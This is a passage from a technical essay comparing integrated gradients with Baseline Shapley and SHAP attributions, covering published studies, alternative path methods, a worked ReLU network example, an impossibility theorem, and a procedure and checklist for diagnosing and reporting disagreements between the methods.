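This near-tie contrasts with the large differences Schut and colleagues found, but the experiments differ. Belahcen and Mussard tested one transition between two digits, which changes far fewer pixels than a typical photograph has. They also used ten steps per pixel, which only approximates integrated gradients. They estimated both rankings from random orders, so a difference of 0.001 in the average probability could easily be sampling error.

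### Language models

Comparisons on language models are less direct. In the closest example, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the model's internal activity as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. They then trained a small network with one hidden layer to predict from 116 of these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative.

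They ranked the 116 features with integrated gradients, with SHAP, and with the gradient multiplied by the change in each feature. The rank correlations between the methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, where 1 means identical rankings. The two gradient-based methods agreed strongly with each other and moderately with SHAP.

This moderate agreement doesn't measure the gap between Shapley and Aumann-Shapley values. Xie and Al-Moubayed computed SHAP with the SHAP package's Deep explainer and 100 background inputs. For a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, the explainer computes integrated gradients averaged over the background inputs (see the discussion of DeepSHAP). Their small network has this form because they explained its score before the conversion to a probability. So they compared integrated gradients from a single baseline with integrated gradients averaged over 100 baselines.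 The disagreement comes from the different baselines and from numerical error.

They also tested whether the rankings predict how features affect GPT-2's output. They increased one feature at a time at the last word of a sentence and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The effect sizes had a rank correlation of 0.279 with the SHAP attributions and 0.278 with integrated gradients. Two methods can therefore rank features noticeably differently and still predict a model's behaviour almost equally well, although both correlations were weak here.

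Other studies of transformers offer even less information about the gap. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reports that, on text classification, SHAP and a Shapley method applied to the input scored best on its metrics, followed by gradient-based methods. These scores rank the methods but don't measure how much their attributions differ. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) used integrated gradients as its main gradient-based method, but used SHAP mainly for qualitative analysis.

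General surveys of disagreement between explanation methods, such as Krishna et al. (2022), are also weak evidence about the gap. They compare methods as practitioners run them, so differences in baselines, value functions and sampling error can contribute to the disagreement they find.

All the comparisons of integrated gradients with exact or nearly converged Baseline Shapley values use small networks. The error for the clothing images combines all the pixels into one number, so it doesn't show how often the two methods disagree about the sign of a pixel's attribution or about which pixels matter most. None of these studies measures the difference for a language model with words as the features.

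## Which intermediate inputs does each method rely on, and are they meaningful?

Baseline Shapley evaluates the model on hybrid inputs, which take some features from the explained input and the rest from the baseline. Integrated gradients evaluates it on blends, in which every feature has moved the same fraction of the way from the baseline to the explained input. The training data may contain nothing like either kind of input. In that case, the network still computes an output, but its training did little to determine that output.

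When the input is a photograph and the baseline is black, the dimmed blends look more natural than the patchwork hybrids, because cameras produce underexposed pictures. When the baseline is a second photograph, the blends look like double exposures.

Consider the sentence "The film was not good", with words as features and a blank token as the baseline. The Shapley hybrids are versions of this sentence with words deleted. "The film was good" is normal English with the opposite meaning, but "The was good" is not a sentence. Integrated gradients moves the embeddings of all five words away from the blank at the same rate. Halfway along, the network receives five lists of numbers that may not correspond to any words, so nobody can say what the right output would be.

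### The case for the straight line

Ward and colleagues argue that the straight line used by integrated gradients usually stays closer to the training data than the edge routes used by Shapley values. Suppose a model uses height and weight, the baseline is a person of 155 cm and 50 kg, and the explained input is a person of 190 cm and 90 kg. The midpoint of the straight line is an ordinary person of 172.5 cm and 70 kg. The edge routes pass through either a person of 190 cm and 50 kg or one of 155 cm and 90 kg, both rare.

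Their experiment used two features and two classes. They drew 300 points from each of two clusters, centred at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and stretched along the line $x_1 = x_2$, so the features were strongly correlated. They trained an ensemble of extremely randomized decision trees on these 600 points and explained its outputs at 20 points on that line, using all 600 as baselines. Because integrated gradients does not work for trees, they used an extension from *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019), which follows the same straight line and credits each jump in the output to the feature whose threshold the line crosses there.

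At first, both methods gave the two features nearly equal credit. Ward and colleagues then added points spread uniformly over the square, retrained the trees and explained the same 20 points with the same 600 baselines. The straight-line attributions stayed relatively stable, but the Shapley values began to favour the first feature with 25 added points. With 100, the first feature's Shapley value was more than twice the second's for some of the 20 points, and with 200 it was up to six times as large.

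The rule that generated the classes explains this movement. The true probability of the second class is almost 0 at $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and almost 1 at $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so only the first feature matters at the corners, and Baseline Shapley would give it all the credit for the change in true probability between the cluster centres. A straight-line method would split the credit almost evenly, because the class changes near the midpoint of the diagonal, where the probability depends on $x_1 + x_2$.

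Without the uniform points, the trees had to extrapolate their outputs near $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The added points corrected those outputs, and the Shapley values moved towards the ones for the true probability. The experiment shows that Shapley values depend on regions where the model had little training data, but not that they describe the model wrongly. Ward and colleagues say they aren't arguing that one method is better, but they recommend the straight line when the application doesn't settle the choice. All three of them helped to develop the straight-line method they tested.

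### Why staying near the data is not enough

An attribution can depend on how the model behaves outside the data even when its path lies entirely within the data. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that, for data that lie only on the line $x_1 = x_2$, one can change a model off the line to produce a desired SHAP explanation without changing any prediction on the line.

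Integrated gradients has a similar but milder weakness. The three models below give identical outputs whenever $x_1 = x_2$. The straight path from the baseline $(0,0)$ to the explained input $(1,1)$ follows this diagonal, which consists entirely of realistic inputs.

| Model | Baseline Shapley | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| $x_1 + x_2 + 10x_1(x_1 - x_2)^2$ | 6, −4 | 1, 1 |
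| $x_1 + x_2 + 10(x_1 - x_2)$ | 11, −9 | 11, −9 |

The extra term in the second model is large at the corner $(1,0)$ but flat near the diagonal, so it changes only the Shapley values. The extra term in the third model is zero on the diagonal but steep across it, so it changes both the Shapley values and the integrated gradients attributions. The outputs along the diagonal determine only the total of the attributions. Integrated gradients divides that total using partial derivatives, which measure how the output changes when one feature changes without the other, and data points on the diagonal don't contain that information.

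### From two features to a deep network

The strong correlation in the experiment gave the straight line an advantage, but the hybrids are more realistic when features are independent. With 100 independent, normally distributed features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a typical input lies about 10 from the origin, give or take 0.7. A hybrid of two typical inputs does too, because it is also a list of 100 independent values. But the midpoint of the two inputs lies only about 7 from the origin, where there are almost no real inputs.

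The type of model also matters. Ward and colleagues note that the trees happened to give sensible predictions where they had no data, and that a smooth model might not. This is a reason to distrust a neural network's output on unusual hybrids and equally on unusual blends.

The most relevant test on a deep network with many features is in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse, 2026), which explains a network that predicts Parkinson's disease from a brain scan and 1,654 genetic variants. Each variant has the value 0, 1 or 2, and the network looks up a learned embedding for each value. It has no embedding for 1.5, so integrated gradients can't interpolate between genotypes and has to interpolate between their embeddings.

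One study compared the straight line between embeddings with its own method, a path from one person's genotype to another's in short steps through the genotypes of real people in the training data. On the straight line, the gradient was on average 2.5 times as large, and its variance from step to step was almost ten times as large. The variant rankings from the two paths had a correlation of only 0.41.

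They also ran Kernel SHAP with the genotypes of real people as background data, and tested all the methods in two ways. First, they ran a deletion test and the matching insertion test on the real network. Second, they simulated a disease with 30 known causal variants, using real human genetic data to preserve the correlations, and measured how well each method recovered those variants. The recovery scores below are for 2,000 simulated people. A perfect score is 1, and chance gives about 0.02.

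| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Recovery, interacting variants | Recovery, additive variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Route through real genotypes | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

Kernel SHAP did clearly better than the straight-line path when the variants interacted, but no better when their effects added up. This fits the theory, since Shapley and Aumann-Shapley values agree for additive models. The deletion and insertion tests use hybrid inputs and so favour SHAP, but the recovery test doesn't have this bias.

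The comparison does not isolate the effect of the intermediate inputs, because SHAP also averages over many baselines. Expected gradients, which averages over baselines too, scored 0.45 on the deletion test, so the baselines probably explain only part of the difference. The real data came from only 217 people, and with 200 simulated people every method recovered the interacting variants poorly. Still, the advantage that Ward and colleagues expected from the straight-line path did not appear in this network.

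### Features that cannot be divided

Ward and colleagues compare switching whole features to adding players to a sports team, where adding half a player makes no sense. They argue that most machine-learning features are different because they vary continuously. Income and pixel brightness do, but marital status, words and genotypes have no halfway values.

For discrete features, integrated gradients can depend on how the model behaves at inputs that cannot occur. Suppose two features can only be 0 or 1. The models $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2^2$ then make the same prediction for every possible input. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, Baseline Shapley gives each feature 1/2 in both models. Integrated gradients gives the first feature 1/2 in the first model and 1/3 in the second, because the two formulas differ at values such as 0.5.

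Switching whole features keeps each value valid, but it can create impossible combinations, such as a 22-year-old applicant with 30 years of work experience. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that interventional Shapley values often rely on such inputs and can mislead when features are strongly correlated. Drawing every absent feature independently makes the problem worse, yet the analysts in that study rated this version the clearest. Conditional value functions avoid impossible combinations, but they give credit to features the model doesn't use.

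Another compromise for text is discretized integrated gradients, which replaces each point between embeddings with the embedding of a real word. As Niwarthana and colleagues point out, it chooses each word separately, so the words together may not form a sentence anyone would write.

### Generalized Integrated Gradients

Some models combine smooth parts with jumps. Merrill and colleagues worked on lending, where a score might combine a neural network with decision trees and then be converted to a rank. Where the output is continuous along the straight line, their method is ordinary integrated gradients. Where the output jumps because the line crosses one feature's threshold, that feature gets the whole jump. They justify this by replacing the jump with a ramp that depends only on that feature, so all of the ramp's slope belongs to that feature, however steep the ramp is.

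If the line crosses the thresholds of several features at the same point, the method divides the jump among those features by their Shapley values, counting a feature as present once it is past its threshold. Suppose a tree returns 1 if both features are at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ crosses both thresholds at once. The tree returns 1 only in the cell beyond both thresholds, so each feature gets 1/2.

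Ward and colleagues state that the method recovers Shapley values for all-or-nothing features modelled by decision trees. This is true if the line crosses all the thresholds at one point, as when every feature goes from 0 to 1 and every threshold is 0.5. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6, the second feature crosses its threshold last and gets all the credit, while Baseline Shapley still gives each feature 1/2. Extremely randomized trees, used in the experiment, draw their thresholds at random, so they rarely meet the condition. Ward and colleagues' printed algorithm also omits simultaneous crossings, though they describe how to add them.

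When the line crosses the thresholds one at a time, the method gives the limit that Shapley values approach as we cut the features into ever smaller steps. It therefore extends the Aumann-Shapley value to jumps, which plain integrated gradients misses. Merrill and colleagues prove that only this method satisfies their axioms, but one axiom excludes Baseline Shapley from the start by requiring attributions to depend only on the model's behaviour near the path. Their theorem also requires every threshold to involve a single feature, so it does not cover the boundary between a neural network's yes and no decisions, which usually depends on many features at once.

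### Other routes through the input space

The Aumann-Shapley value of a model requires a straight path and equal weight for every point on it. Many newer methods change the path or the weights to avoid unrealistic inputs or noisy gradients. Guided Integrated Gradients moves only the features with the smallest partial derivatives at each step, according to Schut and colleagues and *FRInGe* (2026). Sarpong and Commey describe the opposite rule, but correctly note that the method satisfies completeness but not symmetry. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred image and gradually sharpens it.

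Other methods keep the path near the data by using a generative model, which produces realistic images. These methods, several of which are listed in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), depend on the quality of that model. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) also learns its path from data, but states that it does not prove the path stays among realistic inputs.

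These methods still divide the change in output along a path, but they don't compute the Aumann-Shapley value of the original model. If every changing feature keeps moving towards its final value, recoding each feature can make the path straight, and the attributions are then the Aumann-Shapley value of the recoded model. But Guided Integrated Gradients chooses a new path for each model and input, so no single recoding works for all of them.

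*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) keeps the straight line but averages over baselines placed along it, which gives more weight to points near the explained input. If the baselines are spread evenly, the cubic from $(0,0)$ to $(5,1)$ gets attributions of 135 and 27. These add up to 162 rather than the full 216, which fits Samet and Tauman's result that only uniform weights recover the full cost.

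### Causal Integrated Gradients

Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) introduced *Causal Integrated Gradients* for data in which some features cause others, as when one gene regulates another. The user supplies a graph of these relations, and a second model learns to predict each feature from its causes. When a feature's value changes along the path, the method reassigns the predictable part of that feature's credit to its causes.

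For example, suppose a model returns $x_2$ and ignores $x_1$, but $x_1$ causes $x_2$, and a rise of 1 in $x_1$ predicts a rise of 0.8 in $x_2$. From $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_2$. Causal Integrated Gradients gives 0.8 to $x_1$ and 0.2 to $x_2$. Completeness still holds, but the dummy axiom fails because $x_1$ gets credit in a model that doesn't use it.

The result is therefore not the Aumann-Shapley value of the model, though it can be that of a different function. If the causal relations are linear and the calculation follows every chain of causes to its beginning, we can rewrite the model as a function of the part of each feature that its causes don't explain. Ordinary integrated gradients on the rewritten model then gives the same attributions.

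On simulated data with known causes, the method's rankings of the features at the start of the causal graph matched their true causal effects almost perfectly. It also ran on a dataset with 6,941 genes, far more than causal versions of the Shapley value can handle. Michiels and colleagues describe it as "true to the data rather than to the model" and do not intend it for finding a model's peculiarities. Its intermediate inputs are no more realistic than those of integrated gradients, because it evaluates the model at the same points on the straight line.

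### Paths through distributions

In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) replace each point on the path with a probability distribution. Their method, Reveal-IG, measures the model's average output over random inputs from that distribution. For an image, each colour value starts as random noise around the dataset's average, then the noise shrinks while its centre moves to the value in the image. Reveal-IG divides the change in average output among the pixels.

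Reveal-IG is designed to avoid what its paper calls shadows. One test used a model with two features and moved a small bump in the model's output around a circle, while the input being explained stayed fixed, far from the bump. The integrated-gradients attributions for that input changed sharply when the bump crossed the line from the baseline to the input, and Reveal-IG's changed less. On a ResNet-50 image classifier, integrated gradients assigned most of its credit early on the path, where the blended images still look little like the photograph.

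Baseline Shapley is an attribution along a path of distributions, since Owen's formula averages over random hybrid inputs. Reveal-IG uses distributions that narrow gradually instead of switching between two values. If their parameters move in a straight line at constant speed, Reveal-IG gives the Aumann-Shapley value of the averaged model, with the parameters as players. Murphy and Shrestha also reveal each feature in $k$ steps. With one step, the method is SHAP, and with more steps the attributions move towards those of Reveal-IG.

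On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Reveal-IG scored 0.234 and integrated gradients scored 0.076 on a combined insertion and deletion test that ranks pixels by positive attribution. On three tabular datasets, Kernel SHAP did better than both on a similar test. Reveal-IG took about seven times as long as integrated gradients for an image and about a thousand times as long for one of the tabular datasets. Reveal-IG's attributions add up to the change in the average output, not in the model's actual output. Its random images are not realistic either, because it draws each pixel independently and neighbouring pixels in real images tend to have similar colours.

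## What should a practitioner conclude when the two disagree?

When a SHAP chart and an integrated-gradients chart disagree, the model may not be the cause. Sarpong and Commey propose a four-step protocol. The analyst confirms that both methods explain the same output with the same features, compares the baselines and value functions, and measures each method's numerical error against a run that uses more computation. The analyst reports a substantive disagreement only if all of these checks pass.

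Their survey also states a stricter principle, that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, a baseline, a path and a perturbation distribution. Taken literally, this would make the gap between integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley uninformative, because they use different paths by definition. But if both methods use the same output, baseline and features, a gap larger than the numerical error proves that the model is not the sum of an additive function and a multilinear function between the baseline and the input.

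### A procedure

1. Give both programs the same output, baseline and features. For a SHAP program, this means background data that consist of a single input. If the analysis needs many baselines, compare interventional SHAP with expected gradients on the same background inputs.
2. Check that the integrated gradients add up to the change in output. Then double the number of points on the line and check that each attribution stays the same.
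3. Compute the Shapley values exactly if there are few features. Otherwise, run the sampler several times with different random seeds and record how much each attribution varies.
4. Subtract the Shapley values from the integrated gradients. Add up the absolute gaps, halve the sum and divide it by the absolute change in output.
5. If the result is large, look for the pairs of features responsible.

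The halving in step 4 avoids double counting, because any excess on one feature is a shortfall on others. The result is the share of the output change that the two methods assign to different features. If the output barely changes, this share can be huge even when the gaps are tiny, so the sum of absolute attributions is a better divisor. No general cutoff separates large gaps from small ones. A gap deserves attention if it clearly exceeds the numerical error and would change a decision, for instance by reversing a ranking.

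Step 5 computes both attributions while two features vary and all the others stay at the baseline. Both methods give the same attribution for single-feature effects, so any gap here comes from the interaction between the two features. A feature's gaps summed over all its pairs equal its full gap, except for the part due to interactions of three or more features. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, so it makes sense to begin with the features that have the largest gaps.

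Subdividing the features gives the same information without gradients. Belahcen and Mussard suggest starting with eight steps per feature for a neural network. They refine the grid until several refinements in a row change no feature's share by more than about 0.1 percentage points. To save time, they skip any interaction that contributes less than 0.5 percent of the output change, but this can miss a gap between the two methods. In the earlier example of reversed signs, the interaction contributed nothing to the total but moved twice the output change from one feature to the other.

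Ready-made interaction measures have a similar limitation. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) lists several that extend the Shapley value to pairs of features, including SHAP interaction values and the Shapley-Taylor index. With a single baseline, these measures depend only on the hybrid inputs, so they do not measure how an interaction develops inside the box. They can therefore be large even when integrated gradients and Shapley values agree, as they do for the product $x_1x_2$.

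### A worked network

Consider a network with three inputs, four rectified linear units and the output

$$f = 8h_1 - 8h_2 - h_3 + 2h_4,$$

where

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$
$$h_3 = \max(0, x_1 + x_3 - 3), \qquad h_4 = \max(0, x_3).$$

The baseline is $(0,0,0)$ and the explained input is $(3,1,2)$. Every unit is zero at the baseline. The units equal 4, 3, 2 and 2 at the explained input, so the output there is $32 - 24 - 2 + 4 = 10$.

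We first compute integrated gradients by evaluating the gradient at the midpoints of equal intervals on the line. Five points give attributions of 3.6, 1.6 and 3.2, which add up to only 8.4 and so fail the completeness check. Twenty points give 4.8, 2 and 3.2, which add up to 10, and forty points give the same values.

Baseline Shapley needs the outputs at the eight corners of the box:

| Features at their explained values | Output |
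|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 8 |
| $x_2$ | 8 |
| $x_3$ | 4 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 8 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 10 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 12 |
| All | 10 |

With only three features, we can average over all six orders, so there is no sampling error. Sampling would have been a poor choice here because the contribution of $x_1$ ranges from −2 to 8 depending on the order, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. The average over 25 independent random orders would have a standard error of about 0.9, half the gap we want to measure. Reducing the error to a tenth of the gap would take about 600 orders.

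| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 4.8 | 2 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Baseline Shapley | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Gap | 1.8 | −2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The absolute gaps add up to 4. Half of that is 2, or 20 percent of the output change. The ranking changes too, since $x_2$ comes last under integrated gradients and first under Baseline Shapley. The slices show where this comes from:

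| Features that change | Gap for $x_1$ | Gap for $x_2$ | Gap for $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.8 | −2 | 0.2 |

The totals equal the full gaps, so interactions among all three features contribute nothing. Almost all of the disagreement comes from $x_1$ and $x_2$. A plot of the output against these two features, with $x_3$ at zero, rises steeply up to the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and stays at 8 beyond it.

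Either feature can reach the plateau alone, adding 8, but together they also add only 8, so their interaction is −8. Baseline Shapley splits this interaction equally, subtracting 4 from each feature's 8 and leaving each with 4. Under integrated gradients, $x_1$ rises three times as fast as $x_2$ and contributes three quarters of the increase before the plateau, so $x_1$ gets 6 and $x_2$ gets 2. Baseline Shapley approaches the same result when each feature's change is divided into more steps. On this slice, $x_1$ gets 4 with one step per feature, 5.33 with two and 5.83 with four.

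The analyst can conclude that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are substitutes for most of the output, so changing one adds little or nothing once the other has changed. Both methods give $x_3$ a contribution of about 3. The analyst can't say whether $x_1$ or $x_2$ is "more important" without specifying the kind of change.

When explaining many predictions at once, it may help to divide the inputs into regions. *GRANITE* (2026) splits the feature space so that interactions or correlations matter little within each region, which reduces the disagreement between methods. It compares versions of SHAP with PredDiff, so its results don't measure the gap between integrated gradients and SHAP, but the same idea applies to that gap. In the worked network, the output bends along the lines $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ and $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, and the pair $x_1$ and $x_2$ has no gap whenever neither line crosses the box.

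### From patterns to inferences

An even split under Baseline Shapley can mean that the output needs both features or that either one is enough. The analyst can distinguish these cases using the outputs already computed at the hybrid inputs. The table applies to two features, or to a slice on which only two features change.

| Attributions | Output when only one feature changes | Likely behaviour of the model |
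|---|---|---|
| Even under Baseline Shapley, but integrated gradients gives nearly everything to one feature | Stays near the baseline output | The output needs both features, and the favoured one limits it along the straight line |
| Even under Baseline Shapley, but integrated gradients favours the feature that pushes the output up faster along the line | Already near the final output | The output saturates, and either feature is enough |
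| Opposite signs for the same feature | Can look ordinary | The feature's effect changes direction somewhere in the box |
| Nearly equal | Any | No conclusion about the model's form |

The minimum of two numbers produces the pattern in the top row, and the worked network produces the saturation pattern. When the two methods give a feature opposite signs, plotting its partial derivative along the diagonal helps. These are only clues, because many different functions share the same corner outputs and attributions. For two features, a plot of the slice shows why the methods disagree.

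### What a gap does not show

When the two methods disagree, the model's features interact nonlinearly somewhere between their baseline and input values. Neither method is necessarily wrong, since each divides the credit correctly by its own rule. The model isn't necessarily faulty either, because some interactions of this kind are realistic. For example, a crop yield model should level off when water is plentiful, and a production line model should respond to the scarcest part.

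Neither method shows that a feature causes the real outcome. Sarpong and Commey list three claims from published applied work that attributions alone do not support: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. The second claim is false for the worked network, where integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a credit of 4.8 and Baseline Shapley gives it 3, but raising $x_1$ from 3 to 4 lowers the output from 10 to 9.

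The claim about the underlying phenomenon can be wrong even if the attributions describe the model perfectly, because another model may predict equally well while using the inputs differently. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) trained five networks with rectified linear units on the same 1,000 simulated cases, generated by a function in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ play identical roles. All five networks were accurate, with test errors between 0.47 and 0.62 on an outcome with a standard deviation of 4.91.

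The researchers then explained one input at which $x_1$ and $x_2$ had equal values. Four networks gave $x_2$ the larger SHAP attribution, while the network with the second-lowest error gave $x_1$ the larger one. Averaging the networks did not help, as the averaged model still gave 4.65 to $x_2$ and 3.90 to $x_1$. Laberge and colleagues recommend reporting only the comparisons on which all good models agree. Here, that means ranking $x_1$ and $x_2$ above the other two features but not against each other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) also proves that when features are correlated, no ranking can have all the desirable properties, including stability.

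### Matching the method to the question

Baseline Shapley suits questions about replacing one feature value outright with another. For example, a lender comparing an applicant with a reference applicant may want to know how much each entry on the form contributes to the difference in score. Nobody moves gradually from "renting" to "owning", and the hybrids that mix entries from the two forms are other possible applicants, provided the combinations make sense.

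Integrated gradients suits questions about inputs that change gradually and together. If a company plans to expand all its advertising budgets in fixed proportions, its straight-line path matches the plan, and each budget's attribution is its contribution to the modelled growth in sales.

Both methods average over many changes, so a practitioner who wants to know the effect of one particular change needs to calculate it directly. In the worked network, resetting $x_1$ alone from 3 to 0 raises the output from 10 to 12, even though both methods give $x_1$ a positive attribution. The Shapley value of 3 combines the loss of 2 when $x_1$ changes last with the gain of 8 when it changes first.

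The gradient at the explained input gives the effect of a small change there. It is −1 for $x_1$, 0 for $x_2$ and 1 for $x_3$. These values cannot be inferred from the signs or sizes of the attributions. For example, baseline Shapley ranks $x_2$ first, although a small change in $x_2$ has no effect.

### Why agreement is no validation

When the two methods agree, the choice between them makes no difference for that prediction. Their agreement does not independently confirm the attributions, because the methods share the model, the baseline and most of their axioms. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods which satisfy the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. Agreement also provides no evidence that the baseline suits the question or that the attributions support the intended use.

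The strongest example comes from models in which no features interact. For an additive model, both methods give each feature the change in its own component, $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$. This number depends on two points of the component and says nothing about its shape between or beyond them. The following three components all equal 0 at $z = 0$ and 5 at $z = 10$:

| Component | Attribution from both methods | Effect of raising $z$ slightly above 10 |
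|---|---|---|
| $\max(0, z - 5)$ | 5 | Output rises |
| $\min(5, z)$ | 5 | No change |
| $z - 2\max(0, z - 7.5)$ | 5 | Output falls |

A small ReLU network can compute any of them and add arbitrary functions of the other features. The two methods would agree exactly in every case, but a user who wanted to increase the output would still not know whether to raise this feature, lower it or leave it alone.

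### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that any complete and linear attribution method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near an input. This result applies to both integrated gradients and SHAP, which are complete and linear.

The theorem covers two common tasks. In recourse, a person wants to change a prediction, such as a refused loan, and needs to know whether to increase or decrease a feature. In spurious-feature detection, an auditor wants to know whether the output depends on a feature that should not affect it, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. Both tasks depend on how the output changes when one feature varies within some range around the explained input.

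There are two conditions. The class of possible models must contain piecewise linear functions with enough pieces, as networks with rectified linear units do. Some of the baseline data must also lie outside the range of interest, so that the model can vary there without changing its behaviour within the range. With a single baseline, that baseline must lie outside the range.

The proof constructs two additive models that behave in opposite ways near $x$ but have identical attributions. Near $x$, the feature's component has whatever shape the task concerns. Further away, it bends up or down enough that its value at $x$ minus its average over the baseline data equals the required attribution. The table of components above is a small example with a single baseline.

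Suppose a user applies a decision rule to the attributions, possibly a randomized one. The attributions are the same for both models, so the rule outputs "raise the feature" with the same probability $p$ for each. It is then correct with probability $p$ for the model where raising the feature helps, and with probability $1 - p$ for the model where raising it hurts. These two rates, the sensitivity and the specificity, add up to $p + (1 - p) = 1$, the same as for a coin toss that ignores the model.

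This worst-case result shows that for some models, every such rule fails, but not how often this happens with trained networks. A user who knows something about the model that the attributions don't show, for example that its output never falls as income rises, can rule out many of these models and may draw stronger conclusions.

The theorem limits what anyone can infer from a single set of attributions, whether or not another method gives the same numbers. Sarpong and Commey misread it when they summarize it as proof that attribution methods must disagree. The models in the proof are additive, so integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley agree on them exactly.

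### What attributions can still do

Schut and colleagues reply that completeness and linearity limit performance on some tasks but not all, citing their own method, which has both properties and did best in their deletion tests. The reply is sound, because those tests reset pixels all the way to the baseline, while the theorem concerns changes near the input. But good deletion scores are useful only to practitioners who care about deletion, so the defence is a modest one.

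Schut and colleagues urge users to specify what they want an attribution map to show and to check that the method's properties fit that aim. Bilodeau and colleagues give similar advice but go further. Once the task is concrete, they recommend testing it directly by evaluating the model many times. For recourse, the user varies the feature within the range that the person could achieve and records the output. For a spurious feature, the auditor varies the suspect feature and checks whether the output moves by more than a stated tolerance.

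If the range is small enough, the gradient at $x$ can replace repeated evaluation and takes less computation. The theorem does not apply to the gradient, because the gradient does not satisfy completeness. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it can succeed for small local changes. It becomes unreliable once the range is wide enough for the slope to change.

In the worked network, a few evaluations are enough. Lowering $x_1$ from 3 to 2 raises the output to 11, and so does raising $x_3$ from 2 to 3. Changing $x_2$ slightly doesn't change the output. These results describe only the network, so anyone acting on them also needs to know whether the real outcome would change too.

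### What to report

Sarpong and Commey's survey, published in July 2026, ends with a proposed checklist of ten items. Three define the question: the model and output explained, the features and how the chart displays them, and the baseline. Four describe the method: the value function, the path or sampling design, the axioms it satisfies, and the numerical error, including random seeds. The other three cover evidence: a sanity check, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the known failure modes that apply.

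A common sanity check replaces the model's trained weights with random ones. If the attributions hardly change, they don't depend on what the model learned. To show the numerical error in its image-classifier example, the survey reports that the result with 200 points on the line is within 1 percent of the result with 2,000. For its credit-risk example, it reports a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio, so readers know that some hybrid applicants may be unrealistic.

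The checklist covers one method at a time. A comparison of integrated gradients with Shapley values should also state the gap, the error in the gap and the features responsible for it. If the explanation will guide an action, the report should include a direct test of that action. For the worked network, the core of such a report fits in a short table:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Raw score, 0 at the baseline and 10 at the explained input |
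| Features | $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ separately, with signed attributions |
| Baseline | $(0,0,0)$ for both methods |
| Integrated gradients | 4.8, 2 and 3.2, from 20 midpoints; no change with 40 |
| Baseline Shapley | 3, 4 and 3, from all eight corners |
| Gap | 20 percent of the output change |
| Features responsible | $x_1$ and $x_2$, because the output saturates when $x_1 + x_2$ reaches 1 |
| Direct test | Raising $x_1$ by 1 lowers the output by 1; lowering it by 1 raises the output by 1 |
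| Known limits | One baseline; no check that the hybrids and blends resemble real inputs |
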